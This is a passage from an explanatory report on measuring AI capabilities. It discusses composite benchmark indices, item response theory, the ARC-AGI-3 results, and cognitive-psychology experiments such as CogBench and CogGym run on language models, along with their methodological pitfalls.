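and Astra is now half a point ahead. (The figures are approximate, because the company rounds its totals and Astra's 72% comes from a slightly lower effort setting than its total.) The laboratory's weights are no less correct than the company's. Giving each group 25% is a convention, and the previous version of the index gave science and coding 20% each.

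Having few items in a benchmark also makes the combined score less precise. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, and Opus 5.5 scored 59% on it. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error is up to √(0.59 × 0.41 / 70), or about 6 percentage points. With a weight of 15%, this test alone adds a standard error of up to about 0.9 points to the total. The company runs every task three times, which reduces the error from random variation between runs but doesn't make the 70 tasks more representative. Some of the error cancels when two models are tested on the same tasks. Even so, a one-point lead is weak evidence that Opus would also lead on a new set of similar tasks.

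A model can also have more than one score, because users can choose how much reasoning many current models do before they answer. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, but the highest setting costs about ten times as much per task. The score of 35 is just below that of the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at full effort. GPT-6.1 Sol scores three points lower than Opus at full effort but costs about an eighth as much, so many buyers would reasonably prefer it.

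### Why scores from different versions don't compare

On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured. The company's current page for the model, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists a score of 50. The score dropped because the company changed the tests, not because the model got worse.

The ranking changed between versions of the index, so the new tests were not simply harder for every model. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2, which ranked Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra. By September 9, the company was using version 4.3 and reported in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that both models scored 53. On the current version, Astra leads by 57 to 50.

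The choice of tests helps explain the change. Version 5 dropped GDPval-AA, on which Fable had set a record and Astra had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also dropped SciCode, on which Artificial Analysis had found Fable stronger than Astra. None of this suggests favoritism, since the company had been working on version 5 for months and publishes its reasons for each change. But a reader who compared Fable's 66 from September with Astra's 57 from October would get the order of the two models wrong.

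Even a test that keeps its name can change. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but the index uses only 40, because Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If Astra always solves those 30, its 72% on the 40 harder questions would be 84% on the full set. Removing easy questions makes it easier to tell the best models apart, but the meaning of a score then depends on what models could do when the company chose the questions. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for tracking capability over time.

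### The Epoch Capabilities Index and item response theory

Epoch AI designed its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models over several years. The index combines 41 benchmarks, but a model needs results on only four of them to get a score. A plain average wouldn't work because models may be tested on different benchmarks, and a model that scored 60% on a hard benchmark may well be more capable than one that scored 90% on an easy one.

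Educational testers have the same difficulty when pupils sit different exams. Their solution is item response theory, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as a family of mathematical models that link unobservable traits to observed responses. The tester estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together, on a single scale. Epoch does the same with AI models and whole benchmarks. In its simplest form, the fitted curve is

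expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch infers D from the models' results, whereas the demand levels in a later case rate how much of a given ability each item requires.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, because C − D is zero. For a model at 155, s(C − D) is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A model at 160 should score 88%. But between 170 and 175, the expected score rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a few faulty questions could easily hide. This flattening is called saturation, and it is why Epoch needs harder benchmarks to separate strong models.

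Models tested on more than one benchmark connect the old benchmarks to the new ones. Suppose a model scores 73% on benchmark A and 27% on benchmark B, and both have a slope of 0.2. Its capability must be 5 points above A's difficulty and 5 points below B's, so B is 10 points harder than A. Epoch can then compare an old model tested only on A with a new one tested only on B. In practice, Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, from hundreds of results that never fit the curves exactly.

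The zero point and the units are arbitrary. For example, adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the differences between them, and so the predictions, unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It estimates all capabilities and difficulties together, so a new result for one model can also change the scores of others. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in the data from September 1, 2026, and Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5* now gives 152. Scores can therefore differ between versions of the index, though this problem is much milder than the one Artificial Analysis has when it changes its tests.

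Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modeling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. A different S-shaped curve could fit the same benchmark scores about equally well but stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. This has little effect on how models rank, but it matters for estimates of how fast they are improving. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, compared with 6 points a year among earlier models. How much of that acceleration is real depends partly on whether a one-point gain represents the same improvement at 155 as at 130.

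### Four leading models within a point and a half

Epoch publishes an interval with each score, which it finds by refitting the curves to 500 resampled versions of the data. These were the top four models on September 1, 2026:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

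The table gives little reason to call any one of the four models the most capable. All four intervals include the range from 159.3 to 164.4, and all four scores lie inside it. The 1.4 points between first and fourth place amount to about five weeks of progress at the rate Epoch reports. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the models are equally capable. An interval for the difference between two models would be a better test, because errors that raise or lower both scores together would cancel.

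The index is much better at separating models released further apart. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scored 155.1, and its interval of 153.0 to 157.2 lies entirely below Fable 5's. Epoch's highest listed score is now 173, so newer models have clearly overtaken all four.

Resampling measures only the uncertainty that shows up in the data. If developers train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, every resampled version of the data will contain the same inflated results. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) train for benchmarks more aggressively. Developers may also publish only their best scores, a problem Epoch reduces by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

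### Why scores rise together

A single capability score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they do. Statisticians describe this pattern with a general factor, one underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in many scores. Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people's scores on intelligence tests.

The shared quantity need not be a mental ability. Among children aged 5 to 12, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, developers of newer language models have usually used more computing power and data, which improves performance on both law questions and programming problems. Almost all benchmarks also require a model to read English and follow instructions. And developers who want good publicity try to raise their scores on all the well-known benchmarks at once.

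How strongly benchmark scores correlate also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of a part common to both and a part specific to that test. If the common part varies across models with nine times the variance of the specific part, the correlation between the tests is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Among only the leading models, which are much closer together in general level, the two variances might be equal, and the correlation would then be only 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Scores in Epoch's September data range from 54, for a small model released in April 2023, to 162. Even with a strong general factor across that whole range, the best models can differ greatly in what they are good at.

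A general factor helps predict scores on benchmarks a model hasn't been tested on, because the model's overall level is a good first guess. But the factor doesn't show that one mechanism inside the models produces all the results, or that future models will improve at everything together. A developer could train a model heavily on chess alone, for example, and raise its chess ability without improving its other abilities.

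*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) tries to separate capability from model size, and compares two established methods. Latent factor models, the family that includes the general factor, explain scores by hidden capabilities and allow for measurement error. But they leave out model size, so the capabilities they find are often little more than stand-ins for it. Scaling laws predict performance from model size and the amount of training, but they ignore measurement error, so they fit the quirks of particular benchmarks and predict results on new ones badly.

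The paper's "structured capabilities" model combines the two in a chain:

model size → capabilities → benchmark scores, with some error.

A model's size partly determines its capabilities, which in turn influence its scores. The method can therefore account for a small model that is unusually capable for its size, and for a benchmark that measures a capability poorly. On results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the combined model fitted the data better than latent factor models after adjusting for complexity. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar kinds of benchmark better than scaling laws did. This is good evidence that the analysis should treat size and capability separately. The method is harder to apply to the models at the top of the indexes, because companies often keep these models' sizes secret. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed the size of GPT-6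 Astra.

### The quality of the benchmarks underneath

An index also depends on the quality of its benchmarks. The largest check of benchmark quality is Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. For each benchmark, a team of 29 experts recorded the ability it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and its makers' conclusions.

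Most of the papers defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so a benchmark for "reasoning" may rest on a definition that other researchers reject. About 27% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, meaning their makers chose items that were easy to get, such as questions from existing exams. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance.

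Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including that benchmark makers define the ability they want to measure, keep unrelated abilities out of the test, sample tasks representatively, prepare for contamination, and explain why the score supports their conclusion. Their review covers published academic benchmarks, not the private tests in the Artificial Analysis index, which outsiders can't easily assess.

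Combining many benchmarks solves only some of these problems. Chance errors partly cancel in an average, because some tests overstate a model's ability and others understate it, but faults the tests share don't cancel. If eight out of ten benchmarks reuse exam questions, their average will overstate what a model can do for people whose work doesn't look like an exam.

Answer keys also often contain errors, even in prestigious tests. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* summarizes Epoch's check of its own mathematics benchmark. After the corrections, every model's score rose, but the ranking stayed broadly the same. The faulty problems had apparently lowered the models' scores by similar amounts. Errors like this distort estimates of how good models are at mathematics much more than comparisons between models.

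### ARC-AGI-3 and what a total can hide

Two models with almost the same combined score can have very different abilities. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and GPT-5 Pro scores 151, but Opus 4.5 solves 14% of Epoch's chess puzzles and GPT-5 Pro solves 48%. An ability profile, which reports a separate score for each ability, would show this difference.

A combined score can also hide a weakness that all the leading models share. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to expose such weaknesses. AI researcher François Chollet began the series in 2019 with small visual puzzles in which the test-taker has to work out a rule from a few examples. In 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released the third version, ARC-AGI-3, which has 135 simple games without instructions. The player, human or machine, has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach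 it, then apply what it has learned to harder levels.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it was at or near the top of the general indexes. Of the models already released at that point, only its own Pro version scored higher in Epoch's September data. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the Artificial Analysis ranking from June 7, puts GPT-5.5 at 60.2, behind only the newer Claude Opus 4.8. But ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

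These percentages reflect efficiency as well as success, so they are not the share of games solved. A player who clears only the first level of a game scores very little. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions and scored 2.04% for that game. Even so, people with no special training had solved all of the games.

Opus and GPT-5.5 both scored close to zero, but the scores don't show that they failed in different ways. ARC Prize found the differences by reviewing 160 recordings. In the game that earned Opus its 2.04%, the model wrongly assumed that clicking teleported its character, which happened to work on the first level. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't settle on it, and kept comparing the game with others such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The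 scored runs didn't record GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize ran it again in a special mode to get these explanations.

The nine tests in the current Artificial Analysis index don't include ARC-AGI-3. If it were included with a weight of 5%, a model whose ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.43% to 62.7% would gain only about three points on the index.

A jump of that size happened in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup that ARC Prize had used for GPT-5.5, and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write during a game. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the same "high" effort setting, Astra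 scored 54.8% with notes alone and 99.9% with the adapter. Much of the model's apparent difficulty in learning a new game therefore came from its limited memory between moves.

ARC Prize will report both figures from now on because they measure different things. The standard setup compares models from different companies under identical conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to how customers would use the model.

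Astra also compared well with people. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and counted how many actions they needed. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This baseline is demanding because the median covers only people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it succeeded, but now accepts that this was wrong for the best models. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve all of them.

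Before Astra's result, ARC-AGI-3 had shown that a model near the top of the general indexes could fail almost completely at an unfamiliar game. That is no longer true of the best models, and with the adapter the benchmark is close to saturated. ARC Prize calls the result a milestone but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

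## Psychology experiments run on AI models

ARC Prize reviewed recordings of games played by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and worked out how the models had failed. Psychologists usually design an experiment in advance so that its results will depend on how the participant reaches an answer. They predict how the answers should change between conditions that differ in only one respect, then compare the answers across conditions rather than counting correct ones as a benchmark does. The pattern of answers can be informative even if most of them are wrong or the question has no right answer.

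### One task scored in two ways

Psychologists use the horizon task to study how people explore. A player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay different amounts on average. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the player then makes either one or six free choices.

A benchmark would reduce the task to one number, such as average regret, which is the average difference between the expected payout of the better machine and that of the machine the player chose. Lower is better. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, ran a text version of the task on OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 did better than people on this measure, with an average regret of 2.72 compared with 3.24.

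To score the task as an experiment, researchers look at the player's first free choice. Suppose the player has tried machine A three times, for an average of 60 points, and machine B once, for 55. With one choice left, the player should pick A. With six left, trying B will probably earn about 5 points less than A, but if B turns out to average 70, the player gains 10 points on each of the other five choices. Someone who explores deliberately should therefore pick the less familiar machine more often when six choices remain than when one does.

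People do this, but Binz and Schulz found no sign of it in GPT-3, which tended to pick whichever machine it had seen more often. They suspect this tendency came partly from its training to predict the next word, because a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again.

The two results are consistent. In the longer games, GPT-3 started with lower regret than people, but people improved more and had caught up by the end. Six choices are too few for exploration to help much. In a much longer game, a player who never explored could lose a lot, and GPT-3's good score does not reflect that risk.

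### Binz and Schulz's study of GPT-3

"Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3", a 2023 journal article, was an early attempt to treat a language model as a participant in a range of psychology experiments. It began with 12 short written scenarios, many from famous studies. In one, GPT-3 read about Linda, an outspoken and politically active woman, and had to say whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and a feminist. GPT-3 chose the second, as people often do, but the first must be at least as likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 answered six of the 12 scenarios correctly, and its six wrong answers were mistakes that people commonly make.

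Binz and Schulz still did not think GPT-3 could pass for a human participant. Its training data probably included these scenarios or similar ones, and small changes to them led to wrong answers. One scenario involves a taxi accident in a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue. GPT-3 gave roughly the right answer to the original question. When the researchers instead asked for the probability that the taxi was black, it answered 20%, although the city had no black taxis.

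Another scenario shows four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7, and asks which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, which most people get wrong. The researchers then listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, and it chose A and K. The order makes no difference to the logic, so the original success probably depended on the familiar wording. (A later case covers verbal tricks and logic problems that clash with people's beliefs.)

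Binz and Schulz then used computer-generated tasks, starting with more than 13,000 choices between gambles. The largest version of GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, and three smaller versions did no better than chance. The largest version also showed three of six well-known human biases, including a preference for a guaranteed gain over a risky one that is worth slightly more on average.

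The two-step task tests whether a player plans ahead. In each round, the player takes one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. There the player trades with an alien and receives either treasure or junk. Suppose ship X flies to planet Y, its less common destination, and the player receives treasure. A player who repeats whatever worked will take ship X again. A player who has learned where each ship usually goes will switch to ship Y, which is more likely to reach planet Y.

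After a rare trip, GPT-3 became less likely to take the same ship again if it had found treasure, and more likely if it had found junk. A planner would behave this way, whereas people usually mix planning and habit. The total amount of treasure GPT-3 found would not have shown whether its choices resembled planning or habit.

In a test of causal reasoning, GPT-3 was told which of three substances, A, B and C, were in each of 20 wine casks. It was then told either that A produces both B and C, or that B produces A, which produces C. Adding B to a cask should make C more likely only in the second case, but GPT-3 made the same predictions in both. Its answer about adding B was right in the first case, so a benchmark that included only that case would have overstated its causal reasoning.

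### CogBench

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) turned this approach into a reusable set of seven experiments. Together they produce ten behavioral measures, at least one per experiment, that describe how the participant went about the task.

| Experiment | What the participant does | Behavioral measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Estimates which of two urns a ball came from | Weight given to the initial odds; weight given to new evidence |
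| Horizon task | Chooses between two slot machines with one or six choices left | Deliberate exploration; random exploration |
| Restless bandit | Chooses between two machines that sometimes swap payouts, and rates its own confidence | How well confidence matches accuracy |
| Instrumental learning | Learns which symbol in each of four pairs pays better | Speed of learning; tendency to learn more from good results than from bad ones |
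| Two-step task | Chooses spaceships to find treasure | Planning |
| Temporal discounting | Chooses between sums of money available at different times | Preference for early rewards |
| Balloon task | Pumps up a balloon to earn points, and loses them if it bursts | Risk-taking |

The team ran the experiments on 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Meta's LLaMA 2. Six of the experiments also produce a performance score, and GPT-4 and Claude 1 reached human level on five of them. But none of the seven best-known models behaved like people on most of the ten behavioral measures. Six of the seven outscored people on the horizon task, mostly without humanlike exploration, so GPT-3's result was not unique to that model.

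The balloon task shows most clearly that models can behave differently and still earn the same score. The models tended either to take no risks or to risk everything. Two versions of LLaMA 2, one of them trained further for conversation, took opposite approaches and scored the same. Someone choosing between them for a job that involves risk would need to know which approach each one took.

Larger models scored higher and planned more in the two-step task, while the amount of training data made no clear difference. Models also behaved more like people if their developers had used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. On the measures themselves, the average distance from people was 11.7% smaller for RLHF models than for the others. RLHF models looked about twice as similar to people on a two-dimensional map of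 the results, but that figure is less reliable because maps of this kind distort distances.

The estimated effect of model size is less certain because it relies on figures that companies had not published. For example, the analysis puts GPT-4 at 1,760 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The behavioral measures also change with the prompt. When Coda-Forno and colleagues told five models to take a step back and consider the general principles before answering, the planning measure rose by an average of 119%.

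### Clinical vision tests

Neuropsychologists use standard tests to find out which abilities a patient has lost, for instance after a stroke. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2025) ran 51 vision tests, with 1,586 trials in total, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Twenty-nine of the tests came from clinical and research batteries for assessing people's vision, and the rest came from experimental psychology. In some tests the models compared the lengths of lines or matched abstract shapes, and in others they named familiar objects. The human norms used for comparison came from published data for 24 tests and from a new online experiment with 60 people for the other 27.

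Clinicians treat a score as a significant deficit if it is more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. For example, if healthy adults average 90% on a test with a standard deviation of 4 points, the threshold is 82%. When scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of healthy people fall below the threshold on any one test, so a healthy person would fall below it on about one test in 50. Of the 50 tests with a usable threshold, GPT-4o and Claude each fell below it on 18, and Gemini on 16.

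The models named objects from outlines and silhouettes at least as well as people did. They did worse than people mostly on tasks that seem simpler, such as judging length or matching unfamiliar blobs. They could name letters and shapes about as well as people when these were apart, but did much worse when they overlapped. Since the models could evidently recognize the letters and shapes, the difficulty was in separating them.

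In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), Storrs says it would be incredibly rare for a person to have the models' combination of good object recognition and trouble interpreting shapes. People who have trouble interpreting shapes after brain damage usually have trouble recognizing objects too. She suggests that the models' training data contained plenty of named objects but few captions that gave the exact size, shape and position of lines.

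Similar weaknesses appeared in later models. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* tests whether models can combine evidence from distant parts of an image, for example by following a continuous line. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 barely beat chance on two of its variants. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes another set of basic visual tasks, on which Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7% and adults 94.1%. All these models now have stronger successors, and these results are poor evidence of what the successors can see.

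### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found both high scores and unusual behavior in AI models, in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They compared five models with 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks. In one task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many boxes are each color, guesses the color of the box with the coin, and stakes a share of their points on the guess.

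People staked little when the boxes were split 6 to 4 and much more when they were split 9 to 1. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1 staked about 90% every time, and they scored higher than people. If a right guess wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, the expected gain per point staked is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the 6-to-4 split and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the 9-to-1 split. Both gains are positive, so a player who cares only about the average result should always stake a lot. Someone who would be seriously harmed by a big loss should not always do so, and might reasonably prefer an adviser that behaves more like the people in the experiment.

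*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang et al., 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychology tasks. In one, the n-back task, participants see a sequence of items and say whether each one matches the item a fixed number of steps earlier. Some items are lures, which match an item at the wrong distance. Both people and models gave more false alarms on lures than on other items, but the models also gave far more false alarms than people on ordinary items that matched nothing relevant. Looking only at the lure effect would therefore have made the models seem humanlike.

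Hou and colleagues also checked whether tasks that psychologists assign to the same ability predict one another in models. These tasks predicted one another no better than tasks in random groups of the same size. A model's result on one memory task is therefore weak evidence about its memory in general.

The largest comparison so far is by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*. They collected 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly on everyday reasoning, such as who is to blame for an accident or where a falling object will land. They ran these on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so the measure is R², the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's, where 1 means a perfect match. (CogGym covers general-purpose models, unlike Centaur, which researchers trained on people's choices in experiments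 and which comes up in the last case.)

| Format | Best model's R² | Agreement between two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The last column comes from randomly dividing the participants in half and comparing the halves, with a correction for their smaller size. It shows that people agree with one another much more closely than any model agrees with them. Larger models came closer to people, but progress was much slower than on benchmarks for mathematics, science and programming.

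A low R² could also mean that models reason better than people, but Wu and colleagues think this is unlikely. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini also matched people's answers more closely in experiments where its accuracy relative to theirs was higher. This is reasonable evidence for those 11 experiments, but they are a small share of the 258.

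### Memorized tasks and small tests

Psychologists' best-known tasks appear in textbooks, articles and websites, so they are likely to be in AI models' training data. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue against giving human tests directly to AI because of this contamination and because the tests typically have few items.

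Researchers try to reduce memorization in several ways. CogBench generates many of its problems with code. Li and colleagues reworded their tasks and changed the payoffs. Tangtartharakul and Storrs generated 22 of their tests and digitized six more from clinical materials that were not online. These steps make it unlikely that a model has memorized the answers to particular items, but its training data may still describe the best strategy for a well-known kind of task.

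Wu and colleagues tested directly for memorization by showing models materials from published experiments and asking for the paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 of 175. But each of the three models that named the most papers did not match people's answers significantly better on experiments whose titles it guessed more closely. Memorization is therefore less likely to explain the results, although a model could have learned a paper's findings without being able to recall its title.

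The number of trials matters most when researchers draw conclusions from a single test. Some of the clinical vision tests have only five trials. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 41% chance of making at least one mistake in five (1 − 0.9⁵). One mistake lowers its score to 80%, which could count as a deficit if nearly all healthy adults get full marks. The overall finding is much more reliable, because deficits appeared on about a third of the tests and the three models had similar strengths and weaknesses.

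Generating more trials reduces random error, but it doesn't make a narrow task broader. Wu and colleagues gave CogGym its variety by pooling experiments from more than 30 laboratories. Converting each experiment takes only about an hour because an AI agent drafts the conversion and a researcher checks it.

### Giving people and models the same chance

People in an experiment usually receive instructions and practice. In the online part of the vision study, each participant had three practice trials with feedback, while the models had none and saw each trial in a separate request. But the models received larger images and could not get tired. The difference in practice might explain part of the gap between people and models. It can't easily explain why the models could name separate letters but not overlapping ones, because the instructions were the same for both.

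In other cases, preparing the models for the task has changed the result. Lampinen (2024) reexamined a finding that people handle sentences with clauses inside clauses better than language models do, in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* The people had received instructions and training that the models had not. When he gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they outperformed the people. The earlier data also suggested that people may at first have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

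Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines. Researchers use the term "auxiliary task demands" for requirements of a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested, such as giving the answer in a particular form.

Mitchell's talk *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives an example from Hu and Frank (2024), who tested whether small language models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities the models assigned to the sentences showed that they could, but the models did badly when asked for a judgment. A tester who only asked for judgments would have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

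Unclear instructions can have a similar effect. In the Stroop task, people see a color word such as "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink color, which is harder when the word and ink don't match. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tests for the same effect in models, using 10 matching and 90 mismatched images. Most models did much worse on the mismatched images. But the prompt was "What color is the word in this image?", which could refer to the ink or to the color the word names. In one model, the size of the drop depended on the prompt's wording, so some of the apparent Stroop effect may have come from a different reading of the question.

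*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) includes a memory test in which the player opens boxes to look for hidden tokens and has to remember which boxes to avoid. On the easier version, Grok 4.1 Fast scored a perfect 1.00 when the game was in text and 0.01 when it was in images alone. Across the versions with images, it tried to open boxes that didn't exist an average of 78 times, but reopened boxes it had just found empty only about four times. Its low scores therefore reflect its ability to read the grid more than its memory.

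The human score in a comparison can also be faulty. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models a card-sorting test, in which the player discovers a hidden rule from feedback and must notice when it changes. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on the easier text version, above the human score of 0.71, which the researchers calculated without testing any people. They assumed that a healthy person would need at most two wrong guesses before five correct ones, which gives 5/7. Real people may score higher through luck or lower because they lose track of the rule.

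CogGym avoids some of these problems by generating the prompt for models and the web page for people from the same file, which keeps their instructions and answer options closely matched. To check its versions of the experiments, Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of them with 521 new participants. The new answers matched the original participants' answers with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so faulty conversion or unreliable human data can't explain most of the gap on those 15 experiments. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also recommends testing people on the same tasks as the models, and having an independent third party audit the tasks and results.

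### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell brings many of these lessons together in her 2026 article *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*. She takes them from research on babies and animals, which can't explain their own thinking and which adults easily misread. In her talk version, she illustrates them roughly as follows:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in others. A monkey that seems to be smiling is actually terrified.
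2. Be skeptical of every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments to test other explanations.
3. Vary the test items. When Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis changed the order of the alphabet in letter puzzles, people did about as well as before, but GPT models did substantially worse.
4. Find out how the system gets its answers. On a set of simple visual puzzles, models that produced the right answer also stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.
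5. Distinguish performance from competence. When the same puzzles came as images, models sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid.
6. Analyze failures, and take negative results seriously. GPT-4's errors on some tasks made more sense once researchers noticed that it did worse when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text.

Mitchell thinks the principle about control experiments is perhaps the most important and that AI researchers largely ignore it. Her example is a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all of them then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kind behavior. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they changed which scenes included the bounce, the infants preferred the puppet that appeared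 with the bounce. The original team objected that the new scenes had made the climber's goal less clear. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

That debate lasted 17 years, but few AI models stay in use for even two, so a company may withdraw a model before anyone thinks of the right control experiment. Keeping experiments in a form that anyone can rerun, as CogGym does, lets researchers quickly check whether an old result holds for a new model. But new control experiments still depend on a researcher who doubts the result and has an incentive to test it. Mitchell complains that AI conferences often dismiss such follow-up work as "incremental".

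## Human intelligence tests adapted for AI

Single experiments don't establish which abilities a full assessment of a model should cover. Psychologists who design intelligence tests have studied the same question about people for more than a century, and AI researchers have recently begun to use their answers.

### From correlations to abilities

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, classifies human mental abilities based on people's test scores. Suppose 1,000 adults take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, shape puzzles and number series. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but some pairs of tests correlate more strongly. In this example, vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.64, as do shape puzzles and number series, but either of the first two tests correlates with either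 of the last two at only 0.32.

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains such a pattern with a few underlying quantities, called factors. Here it would find one factor for acquired knowledge and another for reasoning. If each test correlates at 0.8 with its own factor, two tests of the same factor should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as they do. Two tests of different factors should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 if the factors themselves correlate at 0.5. People with more knowledge therefore tend to reason better, which a general factor above the other two can explain.

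CHC theory has the same structure on a much larger scale. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which items go together, form a smaller number of broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, with general intelligence at the top. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and notes that almost all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

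The factors describe differences between people. Suppose a fifth test asked whether a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa. Every adult would get full marks, so the scores would not vary and could not correlate with anything. Factor analysis would not reveal this ability, although an adult who lacked it would be badly impaired.

### How the tests became an "AGI score"

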